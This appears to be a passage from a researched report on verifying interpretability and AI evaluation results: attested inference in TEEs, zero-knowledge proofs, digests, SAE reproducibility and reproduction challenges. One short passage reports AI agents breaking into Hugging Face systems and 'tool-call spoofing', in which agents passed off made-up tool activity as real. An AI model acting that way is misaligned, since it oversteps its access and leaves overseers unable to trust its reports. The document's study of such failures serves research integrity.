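This links the secret weights to the numbers, which a digest alone does not do. A second TEE can later serve the same weights to customers and attest that each answer came from the model with that digest.

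The prototype ran a compressed 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on CPUs because the chosen type of TEE had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. According to the prices in their results, however, 21.7 is the ratio for a CPU without a TEE, and the ratio with a TEE is about 48. Compression also matters for interpretability, because patching scores measured on the 4-bit model may not hold for the original. In an optional step of the protocol, a TEE attests that a compressed model derives from a particular original, but this doesn't make their internal values equal.

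Newer graphics cards have their own confidential mode, with far lower overhead. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared runs on the same machine with the protection on and off. The protection slowed well-configured inference by about 1–3%, inference with standard software by 30–40%, and training by 10–13%. They work for the company Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

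A patching experiment would probably slow down by more than 3%. Most of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from sending commands to the card, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. Fast inference software records a whole step once and replays it as one command, which kept the slowdown to 4% in a synthetic test. When the program sent each operation separately, the step took 2.41 times as long. Interpretability code usually sends operations separately because it interrupts the model to read or overwrite values. The slowdown is acceptable for a job that takes a few minutes.

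Schnabl and colleagues let only a single aggregated result leave the TEE, since malicious test code could otherwise write the weights into its report. Releasing a list of 144 scores poses little risk. A trained probe or SAE reveals more about the model because it describes directions in its internal space, and a company may refuse to release it. The company could instead publish a digest of the probe and have the TEE attest to the probe's accuracy, but readers would not be able to use the probe.

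The reliability of an attestation depends on the chip maker's honesty and engineering. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, warns that nothing in the protocol prevents a manufacturer that cooperates with a spy agency from issuing valid attestations for a fake TEE. Running the same experiment on hardware from two manufacturers makes forgery harder, but it also gives thieves two places to attack. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), researchers disclosed practical attacks in 2025 that extract secrets from TEEs if the attacker has physical access to the machine. These secrets can include the signing keys, which let the attacker forge attestations. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate design for attesting to properties of secret software, therefore recommends that a neutral third party host the hardware. This is awkward for an AI company, because the company being checked would also own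 the data centre. Some companies are already interested in TEEs for another reason. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on using them to protect weights and customers' data.

### Proving the computation mathematically

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust a chip maker or an auditor. In the notation of Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, the company first publishes a commitment $C_W$, a short value that fixes the weights $W$ as a digest would. It then proves that

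$$y = F(W, x, r)$$

for weights that match $C_W$, where *x* is the prompt, *r* the random seed, *y* the output and *F* the model's computation. The checker also has to compare the commitment with the one that the company announced for this model, a step that *NanoZK* (2026) lists explicitly. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the checker learns nothing about the weights except that the statement is true.

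Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, shows how checking can be cheaper than computing. To test a claimed product *C* of two *n*-by-*n* matrices *A* and *B*, choose a random vector *v* and see whether

$$A(Bv) = Cv$$

This check takes about 3*n*² multiplications, while the textbook method for computing the product takes *n*³. In arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*, or about one in two billion for a prime of the size Sable uses. The numbers must stay small enough not to wrap around, because otherwise a cheat could replace a number with another that is equal modulo *p*, as 10 and 3 are modulo 7. Proof systems build on the same idea by having the prover commit to the weights and intermediate values. A hash of those commitments determines the random tests, so the prover can't pick values to suit them.

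The largest model in the table has about 400 billion parameters, of which it uses 16 billion for each token:

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check | Hides weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | One inference | 388 s | 2.4 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | The next token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 s | About 21 s | Yes |

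The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The figures for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, come from *Maverick* (2026), a paper that shares its name with the model. The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so their times can't be used to rank them. All three models have public weights. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and Song puts FlashProve's time at 71 to 93 times what a normal server needs to read the prompt. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) found that the most resource-intensive part changes with the proof system and the length of the input, so there is no single bottleneck to remove. Policy analyses have called such proofs promising but impractical for the largest models. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, writing about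 proofs of training, dispute that the obstacle is fundamental.

Proofs can take less computation if the weights don't have to stay secret. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* opens only a few randomly chosen paths through the computation, which takes milliseconds, but each proof contains some of the weights. Sable isn't zero-knowledge either, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights.

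All three systems in the table replace the model with a version that uses only integers, because a proof needs a computation with one exact answer and floating-point rounding varies between runs. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the usual 16-bit model at only 86.3% of positions, although its score on a broad knowledge test was 1.4 points lower. A proof about the integer version therefore does not establish the patching scores of the model that customers use. The researcher would have to run her experiment on both versions and report how far the scores differ.

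Song's own design tries to avoid the replacement by checking random samples of the real floating-point run against a rounding tolerance. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. That may be acceptable for catching a company that serves a cheaper model, but a false value for one attention head would be far too small to detect. The design is also at an early stage, and its main test used a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

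These systems prove ordinary inference, not interpretability experiments. A patched run is an ordinary run in which one value comes from elsewhere, so a prover could commit to the clean value first and then include the replacement in *F*. Other computations can already be proved. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers parts of the training of models with up to 13 billion parameters, taking 131 seconds for the largest. Solberg reports that an earlier system, zkGPT, proves one GPT-2 inference in about 22 seconds on a CPU, which gives a rough estimate for patching. At that rate, proving all 73,000 runs would take nearly 19 days. If a public randomness beacon picked 50 of the top head's rows, proving only those would take about 18 minutes.

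### A proposal to combine hashes, recorded tests and escrow

A proposal from 2026 combines several of these substitutes for the safety tests that AI companies run before a release. Its starting point is that "Model 4.5" today and "Model 4.5" tomorrow may be different models, and outsiders can't tell. It has three steps:

1. Each version that a company deploys carries an identity hash as part of its name, and others can replay its outputs under deterministic inference.
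2. The company runs its published safety tests inside a TEE, which records the complete transcripts, the hashes of the inputs and an attestation.
3. The company puts an identical copy of the deployed system in escrow and commits in advance to a schedule for releasing it, for instance once public models are at least as capable in every area of risk that it tracks.

Until the release, zero-knowledge proofs could show that particular outputs came from the committed model. An attested patching experiment would fit into the second step without changes, although the proposal doesn't mention interpretability.

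The identity hash takes the least work to produce, but it is also the easiest part to get wrong. A deployed system includes hidden instructions, filters and compression settings as well as weights, so a hash of the weights alone would stay the same when the company changed any of the others. A hash of everything would change with every minor edit, and competitors could see how often the company updates its system. The company could also run a different system under a name that contains the hash, and customers would need attestations or proofs to detect this before the escrow opens.

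The proposal could still work without deterministic inference, which is slow and tied to particular hardware. Once the weights are public, checkers can compare outputs within a tolerance, as they do for open models.

Secrecy is a harder problem because complete transcripts of dangerous-capability tests contain the dangerous questions and perhaps the answers. Publishing them would also spoil the tests for later models. The company could publish digests of the transcripts and show the text to a few auditors, but readers would again have to trust someone. Putting the model in escrow creates another copy that could be stolen, and after the release anyone could retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Someone would also have to decide when public models have caught up in every area of risk, and the company has reasons to say that they have not.

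The recording step has the same gap as sealed predictions, because the company could try ten versions of a test outside the TEE and record only the one its model passes. To prevent this, the company would have to publish the test plan, or at least a digest of it, before the model finishes training.

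## Judging what a passed check establishes

A result can pass every check and still leave the reader believing something false. The table gives an example from the running experiment for each kind of check.

| Passed check | What it supports | A false claim that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Matching digest | The file is the one whose digest the reader already trusted | "GPT-2 small produced these 144 scores." The researcher made them up before hashing them |
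| Valid signature | Whoever controls the signer's key or account signed exactly these files | "These are all the runs I did." She deleted the failed ones before signing |
| Early timestamp | The file existed by that date | "I predicted head 9.9 before I ran the experiment." She ran it a week earlier |
| Successful rerun | The released code and prompts give the reported numbers | "The score measures the choice between the two names." Her code looks up the wrong tokens |
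| Successful replication | The effect also appears with new sentences, code or models | "The model can't choose the name without head 9.9." Backup heads take over when it is missing |

Passing one check doesn't make the others unnecessary. After a successful rerun, for example, the checker still doesn't know who wrote the files or when.

### Verified results that mislead

Invented rows in `raw.csv` pass every check that doesn't run the model again. If an AI agent ran the experiment, the researcher might not know they were invented. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. The reviewers found "tool-call spoofing" in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which presumably means that agents passed off made-up tool activity as real. Hashing and signing such a transcript preserves its false entries.

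Unreported runs are harder to catch because the published run is real and rerunning it succeeds. Its manifest contains no record of the 19 versions she discarded, just as one sealed prediction contains no record of the other 143.

A rerun also won't reveal a bug in the metric, because the checker runs the same code. GPT-2 has one token for " Mary" with a space in front and a different one for "Mary" without it. In the middle of a sentence, the model normally predicts the token with the space. If `patch.py` looks up the tokens without the space, it compares the logits for continuations that read "toMary" and "toJohn". Those logits probably rise and fall with the correct ones, so the scores would look reasonable, and the checker would get 0.30 for head 9.9 just as she did. To find the bug, he has to read the code or write his own. Her manifest wouldn't help, because its `metric` field gives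 the formula but not the tokens.

She could also choose sentences that favour one head. Suppose heads 9.6 and 9.9 matter equally on average, and the gap between their scores is normally distributed across sentence pairs with a standard deviation of 0.05. If she generates 5,000 pairs and keeps the 500 that favour head 9.9 most, its average lead will be about 0.09, which is more than the 0.06 in her published results. `prompts.json` would still match its digest, and every rerun on it would reproduce the lead. Lan and colleagues recommend testing on random samples or the full data and reporting the cases where a method fails. Testing on new sentences generated from a public random seed would also show that the lead isn't real.

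New sentences don't help if they share the flaw of the old ones. In all 500 pairs, the indirect object is also the only name that appears once. Head 9.9 might therefore be responding to the unrepeated name rather than to the indirect object. The claim about indirect objects would then fit these pairs, and any new sentences with the same structure, only by accident. A better test is "After Mary and John reached the station and Mary sat down, John handed a ticket to". Both names appear twice, but "Mary" is still the right answer. If the head loses its influence on sentences like this, the claim needs rewording, even though every file and number in the release is correct.

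### The digests in the "Frozen 12B" report

Digests can also refer to files that most readers will never see. Schelpe (2026), in *A Frozen 12B Beats Frontier Models on Verified Work*, presents Galahad, a commercial system from Corbenic AI. It combines a 12-billion-parameter language model, with no further training, and a store of solved problems. Once the system has solved one problem of a given type and the solution has passed a check, it stores the method and applies it to new inputs. Schelpe reports 180 correct answers out of 180 across nine types of problem, without the model generating any tokens. Three other models got the same score.

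The claim covers only problems the system has already solved, which is narrower than the title suggests. Schelpe says frontier models are far better at solving new problems. The comparison is on cost, speed, repeatability and prior checking, and it relies on published scores and prices for the frontier models.

According to Schelpe, a public repository lists the SHA-256 digests of all 41 result files behind the report. The files are available only under a non-disclosure agreement, and the report deliberately omits the architecture, algorithms and configuration. A table in its appendix marks every measured result "banked, hashed".

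A reader who signs the agreement and receives a file can check that it matches, byte for byte, the file whose digest is on the list. If the reader also has a copy of the list from the day of publication, a match shows that nobody has changed the file since then. Two readers who have signed can also confirm that they received the same file.

Readers without the files can't verify anything yet, because a digest looks like 64 random hexadecimal digits and they can't tell 41 real digests from 41 made-up ones. Even if a reader has a file and its digest matches, the match doesn't show that a particular model produced the answers, that the company kept all its runs or that the tests were fair. One of the hashed files is a review of competing products, which found none that combines the same features. A matching digest shows that the review's text hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not whether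 the search behind it was thorough.

In a test of retrieval, the step that finds the right item in the store, Galahad's exact lookup made no errors among 4,500 items, while an approximate method chose the wrong item 94.3% of the time. Schelpe presents this as a warning to an industry that relies on approximate search. But the report also calls the approximate method "deliberately lossy", so the 94.3% figure may be accurate but still be weak evidence about the search systems that companies use.

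None of this is evidence against the 180 correct answers. If the store contains a correct program for each type of problem, running it on new inputs should give the right answer every time, whichever model is used with it. Schelpe says much the same, reporting that the system solved nothing with an empty store, and that with a solution written by someone else it answered 30 out of 30 new cases while the model "emitted nothing". Readers may disagree about whether this amounts to a 12-billion-parameter model beating a frontier model, and they can't settle that from the 41 files.

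The report's public test page is more useful to outsiders than the digests. Visitors can compare the model with and without the store, repeat a query to see whether the answer changes, and check whether the answer is right. They still have to trust the token counts and energy figures, which come from the company's own software. Publishing the 180 inputs and answers would let anyone check those too, and would probably reveal little about the method.

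### When an exact rerun settles too little

An exact rerun can settle little in research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), even when all the files are public. Suppose a paper makes a claim about feature 1,204 and gives the digest of its SAE. A checker can load the same SAE and reproduce the reported activations exactly, but this doesn't show whether the feature reflects something in the language model or an accident of training.

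Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small public language model. Both read the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. It did this twice, once with the weights that detect a feature and once with the weights that write it back. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

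The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of these orphans look meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when it would be active. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE responded to letters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. Someone who checked the released SAE would find the legal feature convincing, but might not find it after retraining the SAE from another seed.

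The overlap depends on the SAE's design. SAEs with the older ReLU activation function shared more features, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs had found over 90% of features in common. Using the same seed can also increase the overlap. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Another group had used that collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the group's positive results probably depended on the shared seed. This is a good reason to list every SAE's seed in a manifest.

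Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partly reassuring explanation. They estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's internal values and preserve its predictions. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, though, they covered the same small regions of the model's internal space from one seed to the next. Different seeds may therefore describe the same region with different features, much as two people can describe one tabletop with differently angled pairs of axes. If so, a claim about the region would be more likely to hold across seeds than a claim about one of its unstable features.

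The amount of training data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four types of SAE on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The smaller budgets often came close to the reference in reconstructing the model's values, but the individual features were another matter. These are the results for one type, BatchTopK, on the model Gemma 2 2B:

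| Training tokens | Both pairings choose the same partner | Shared by the 0.7 standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Features in the middle column can still be poor matches for their partners. In one pair of moderately similar features from a ReLU SAE, the feature from the small run responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code. The runs almost certainly started from the same random weights, since two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same feature number in both SAEs. If so, even the same starting weights don't guarantee the same features when the data differ.

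### SAE scores that can be repeated and still mislead

An SAE can score well on a standard test while missing most of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs reproduced 71% of the variance in the data. But three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%.

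They then trained SAEs on real language models with part of each SAE held at random values. One version fixed the weights that detect features, another fixed the directions that represent them, and a third let those directions move only slightly from their random start. If the standard tests measure whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, these handicapped versions should do much worse. They did not:

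| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features, as scored by a language model | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a concept with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Each of these SAEs is only partly random, and the rest of it still learns. In the third version, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to that start. An interpretability score of 0.90 is weak evidence of meaningful features when a partly random SAE gets 0.87. But because the partly random SAEs also learn, the results don't show that trained SAEs have learned nothing.

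A gap of 0.03 could also be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the usual collection of SAE tests, partly by running each test five times on one unchanged SAE with different random seeds. For a difference between two single scores to be statistically reliable, it had to be at least 0.016 for interpretability and 0.035 for finding a concept with a single feature. By this rough measure, the fully trained SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues have a small but real lead in interpretability, but their lead in finding concepts may be chance.

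Other tests were far noisier. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the features most closely tied to one category, such as a profession, and measures whether this harms a classifier for that category more than classifiers for other categories. With 50 features removed, the average score was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 0.021. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, someone who runs this test with ten seeds and reports the best result can expect about 0.126, a third above the average. A checker could then reproduce that score exactly if the manifest lists the seed.

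With 500 features removed, scores on TPP and a related test, Spurious Correlation Removal, fell as training went on. Taken at face value, these results would mean that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin points out that a score can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing.

Chanin also trained four slightly different versions of one SAE design, using three seeds for each. Only seven of the 34 measures distinguished the versions with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine other measures, the best version was different for each seed. A paper that reports one run of each version could therefore publish every file, pass every rerun and still recommend a version that scored best by chance.

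### Two explanations of one kind of network

Checkers can at least measure the effects of different seeds and noisy scores. But in the dispute that Lan and colleagues use to argue for better auditing, both sides had sound measurements and disagreed about how to interpret them.

The network learns to combine permutations. A permutation is a way of rearranging objects, and five objects have 120 of them. The network receives two permutations of five objects, *a* and *b*, and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as carrying out both. It has one hidden layer and only 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can test it completely.

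Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained it with matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ to every permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. According to this explanation, the network turns its inputs into such matrices, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer *c* the score

$$\text{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

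Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and *c*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *c*. The score is highest when *c* is the correct answer. Two patterns predicted by this formula accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only those two patterns, the network's error on test data (its loss) fell by 70%.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks with the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. In their account, neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all permutations that put object 4 in first place. Each neuron helps to rule out one coset, and together they leave only one permutation. As the account predicted, flipping the sign of one input's contribution to the neurons reduced accuracy to 0%, while flipping both left it at 100%. They found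 no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, where the matrices are single numbers. They argued that the formula matches the outputs only because it rises and falls with the number of cosets that two permutations share.

No digest could have settled this, because the two teams could have studied the same network, agreed on all its outputs and still disagreed about how it worked.

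Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly. Neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. In the new account, the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, which produces both the matrix patterns and the cosets. Wu and colleagues then tested explanations by turning them into programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy:

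1. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, it calculates the smallest possible lead of the right answer over the best wrong one in the idealised network.
3. It calculates the largest amount by which the real network's outputs could reduce that lead.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. On these, the real network must be right.

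Trying all 14,400 inputs would give the exact accuracy, so the explanation is useful only if the program gets a good guarantee in less time. On 100 new networks, trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and gave an accuracy of 100%. The program based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half, and many of those deviated from the account. The program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network.

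That 0% doesn't refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues had to translate the coset team's informal explanation into a program themselves, and they concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. Another of their experiments is more worrying for interpretability in general. They repeated the coset team's interventions on a network that could not work by cosets, and the results pointed in the same direction, so passing those tests was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

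### What a digest contributes to an argument

Integrity checks could still have made the dispute over permutations easier to follow. Stander and colleagues could not reproduce some of the earlier evidence in the networks they trained. The original finding may have been wrong, their analysis may have differed, or the networks may have learned different things. The last is a real possibility because Chughtai and colleagues had found that the matrices a network uses vary with the random seed. The two teams could have ruled it out by analysing the same saved network, identified by a published digest.

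A digest also lets readers detect later changes to the evidence. Suppose a critic tells the hypothetical researcher that every sentence in `prompts.json` has only one unrepeated name. Without a digest, she could add better sentences to the file and say they had always been there. If the paper includes a digest, she would have to publish the new file as a second version, and readers would see that it came after the criticism.

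However, a seal may make a weak result look strong. Lan and colleagues warn of a "false sense of rigor" when a study passes a checklist, and they want any standard to count as one consideration among many. Digests can lead to the same mistake because they look technical and people call files that pass "verified", a word that readers easily extend to the claim. None of the studies above measured how much a seal influences readers, so the size of the problem is unknown.

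The worry is reasonable, but it is a better argument against vague labels than against hashing. Leaving out the digests would not make invented measurements or a faulty metric easier to find, and it would make later changes easier to hide. Readers should not treat a digest as a sign of quality, because computing one takes a fraction of a second whether the file contains careful work or random numbers. Releasing the file is a better sign, because it gives critics a chance to find mistakes. By that standard, the public test page counts for more in Schelpe's favour than the 41 digests do.

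A registry or journal can reduce the risk by replacing the word "verified" with a list of what people have checked. For the running example, it might read:

```
Files:        match the digest printed in the paper
Date:         outside timestamp, 12 October 2026
Rerun:        144 scores within 0.0005 (one checker, same code)
New data:     not tested
Explanation:  not tested on sentences that repeat both names
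```

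## What interpretability researchers release, and what others reproduce

A label like this requires files and someone willing to check them. Nobody appears to have counted how many interpretability papers release their code, prompts, raw measurements or trained probes, so the closest figures are for machine learning as a whole.

### Release practice by type of file

For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five large AI conferences. Among the papers that reported experiments, the share with a link to open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. The model checked only whether a paper mentioned a link, so an empty or deleted repository counts the same as a working one.

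In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI system trace the results of 100 random experimental papers from the NeurIPS 2025 main track back to the code that produced them. Code was available for 87 papers, but the system found the code behind every result it traced in only 8 of them. That count may be too low, because the system can overlook code that exists. The system also reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or code that differs from the paper's description. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these and judged 10% wrong or trivial.

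Interpretability repositories have similar gaps. In the 30 projects that Bai and colleagues examined, checks on whether the code ran and calculated the right thing failed 60% of the time on average. Many of the errors came from missing packages or code written for internal model values of a different shape. AI agents produced 20 of those projects, so the 60% doesn't describe human practice.

For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the trained weights matter as much as the code, because a retrained SAE may have different features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes with code on GitHub and SAE checkpoints on Hugging Face. Balogh's archive instead has scripts that retrain the SAEs. There is no count of how common each practice is. Size is a fair reason to leave out a large SAE but not a linear probe, since a probe on one layer of GPT-2 small consists of 769 numbers, or about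 three kilobytes.

Prompts usually come with the code. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), for example, links to one GitHub repository for the code and data behind its analyses.

Psychology gives a better idea of what happens when raw data or the steps for processing them are missing. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that checked 64 articles from one journal. The teams fully reproduced 58.2% of articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, and 28.4% when they started from the raw data. The hard part was reconstructing how the authors had cleaned the data, excluded cases and built their variables. Interpretability researchers have an advantage when raw data are lost. If the researcher in the running example loses `raw.csv`, a checker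 can run GPT-2 small on her prompts again, but a psychologist can't repeat an experiment on the same people as if they hadn't already taken part.

Logs of failed runs are probably the files researchers release least often, and there are no figures on them even for machine learning generally. NeurIPS asks authors to disclose whether the whole project used more computing power than the experiments in the paper, for instance on failed attempts. A researcher could satisfy that request with a sentence about extra GPU hours, without disclosing that she had tried 20 versions of her analysis.

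### What the conferences require

NeurIPS authors fill in a checklist that appears with the paper. One item is whether they provide open access to data and code, with enough instructions to reproduce the main results. The guidance mentions raw, intermediate and generated data, which would include `raw.csv`. But authors may answer "No", and reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark.

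A "Yes" can also mean less than a reader expects. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) answers "Yes" on the grounds that all the data and models it used are publicly available. The justification doesn't mention the code for the new method or the SAEs it produced, so a reader has to look for them elsewhere. Iversen and colleagues note that reviewers rarely compare such answers with the files.

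ICML introduced a checklist in 2023, according to Coakley and colleagues. The checklist encourages authors to share code but does not require it. Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) use a responsible research checklist, in which authors describe their settings, computing budget and software, and the licences of any files they release. BlackboxNLP, the yearly workshop on interpreting language models, uses the ACL's paper format. Entrants in the circuit track of its 2025 competition had to upload files because the organisers needed them to score the circuits.

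None of these rules requires a hash or a manifest, so an author can comply fully by linking to a GitHub repository whose contents can change afterward.

It is also unclear how much checklists achieve. Coakley and colleagues tracked seven facts that help with reproduction, such as open code, dataset splits and hardware, at each of the five conferences. They compared how fast reporting of each fact was rising before and after the conference introduced its checklist or guideline. Growth was faster afterwards in 15 of the 35 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce. This test can understate the effect of checklists, because reporting that is already common has little room to grow faster. By 2024, for example, 91% of experimental papers used open datasets.

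Hardware reporting was the exception. It grew faster than before at all five conferences, and at NeurIPS its growth rose from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points a year. An author can name a graphics card in one sentence, but releasing usable code can take weeks. If this difference in effort explains the exception, asking authors for digests might work better than the overall result suggests, because printing a digest is also quick.

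### Releases from four research groups

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, from December 2025, is among the largest releases of trained interpretability tools. It includes SAEs and transcoders for the open Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. People who disagree about one of its features can therefore examine the same feature in the same model. Almost no one else could retrain the set, since Google DeepMind reported storing about 110 petabytes of data for the project.

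Anthropic has published many of the field's best-known findings, but they concern its closed Claude models, so outsiders can test the methods on other models but can't check the original measurements. Participants in Anthropic's fellows programme made some of these methods easier to test by building circuit-tracer, an open-source library that traces circuits in open models such as Gemma 2 2B.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has published 154 checkpoints from different stages of training for each of its Pythia language models, along with the training data in the order it was used. Anyone checking a result can use the checkpoints to see when a head or feature first appears, which they can't learn from the final weights. OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai, released Llama Scope, a set of 256 SAEs that covers every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, along with the code for training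 the SAEs. Meta has not released Llama's training data.

Four groups are too few to say whether companies or universities share more. Across AI research, Coakley and colleagues found no systematic difference. Papers with at least one industry author reported a given fact more often in 200 of 378 comparisons, and purely academic papers did so in 177.

None of the four groups appears to routinely include a signed manifest in its releases, though weights on the Hugging Face Hub have the Hub's own commits and digests.

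### How often results reproduce

Coakley and colleagues estimate that 64% of the experimental papers from 2024 would reproduce. They did not rerun any. They took the 64% of papers with open code and data, and the 27% with open data only, and multiplied each share by a success rate from an earlier study:

$$0.64 \times 0.86 + 0.27 \times 0.33 \approx 0.64$$

The 86% figure comes from six successes in seven papers, and the 33% from five in fifteen. Six out of seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 97%, so the 86% is a very rough estimate, as Coakley and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite a researcher who tried to reproduce 255 papers by writing the code from scratch and succeeded with 63.4% of them.

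The ICML 2026 challenge, which Hugging Face organised with alphaXiv, a site for discussing preprints, produced far more attempts. A published summary of the account by Abid of Hugging Face counts 1,221 participants, whose 6,816 logbooks gave these results:

| Outcome | Papers | Share of the 2,226 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | about 512 | 23% |
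| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 | 11% |

The rows overlap because a paper can have both a verified claim and a falsified one. At least 26% of the papers had neither. Many of the inconclusive cases were due to missing files or tests that were too small.

The 51% is not a reproduction rate for ICML, because a paper counts if one claim was verified, however many others failed or went untested. Participants also chose which papers to test, and they had reason to prefer those with working code and modest hardware needs.

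Participants in the challenge did find real errors, namely a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function that differed between the theory and the code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that also caused errors in Balogh's script. Some authors confirmed the problems and began corrections. Reviewers also overturned some of the supposed falsifications, so logbooks need to be checked as much as papers do.

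### The judge, the points and the conflicts

An automated judge graded every claim using the evidence in the logbook. The rules Hugging Face (2026) published gave two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification, one for a small-scale ("toy") reproduction and none for anything else. Scoring both full verdicts equally was a good choice because it removed the temptation to agree with the paper, but an honest inconclusive result earned no points.

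The ranking also rewarded volume. In a reply to a post by ProCreations, who came second, another user rebuilt the leaderboard from the public records, and it listed 363 and 352 logbooks for the top two participants. Over the 19-day challenge, each averaged more than 18 papers a day, too many to supervise the experiments closely.

According to the same reply, one language model, GLM-5.2, issued all 6,885 verdict records. With a single judge, everyone is assessed in the same way, but the judge's biases affect every total. *RECLAIM* (2026), which also tests agents on reproducing papers, cites a study in which the share of AI-written papers rated comparable to the human original was 13.64% or 81.82%, depending on the judging model.

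Some of the tests were very small. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tried to reproduce a paper about PipeSD, a system that splits a language model's work between the cloud and nearby devices. According to the logbook, a commercial model answered ten maths problems, twice each, and got 70% right. This accuracy is no evidence of how fast PipeSD runs, but JIghomena estimated that the test was worth four points.

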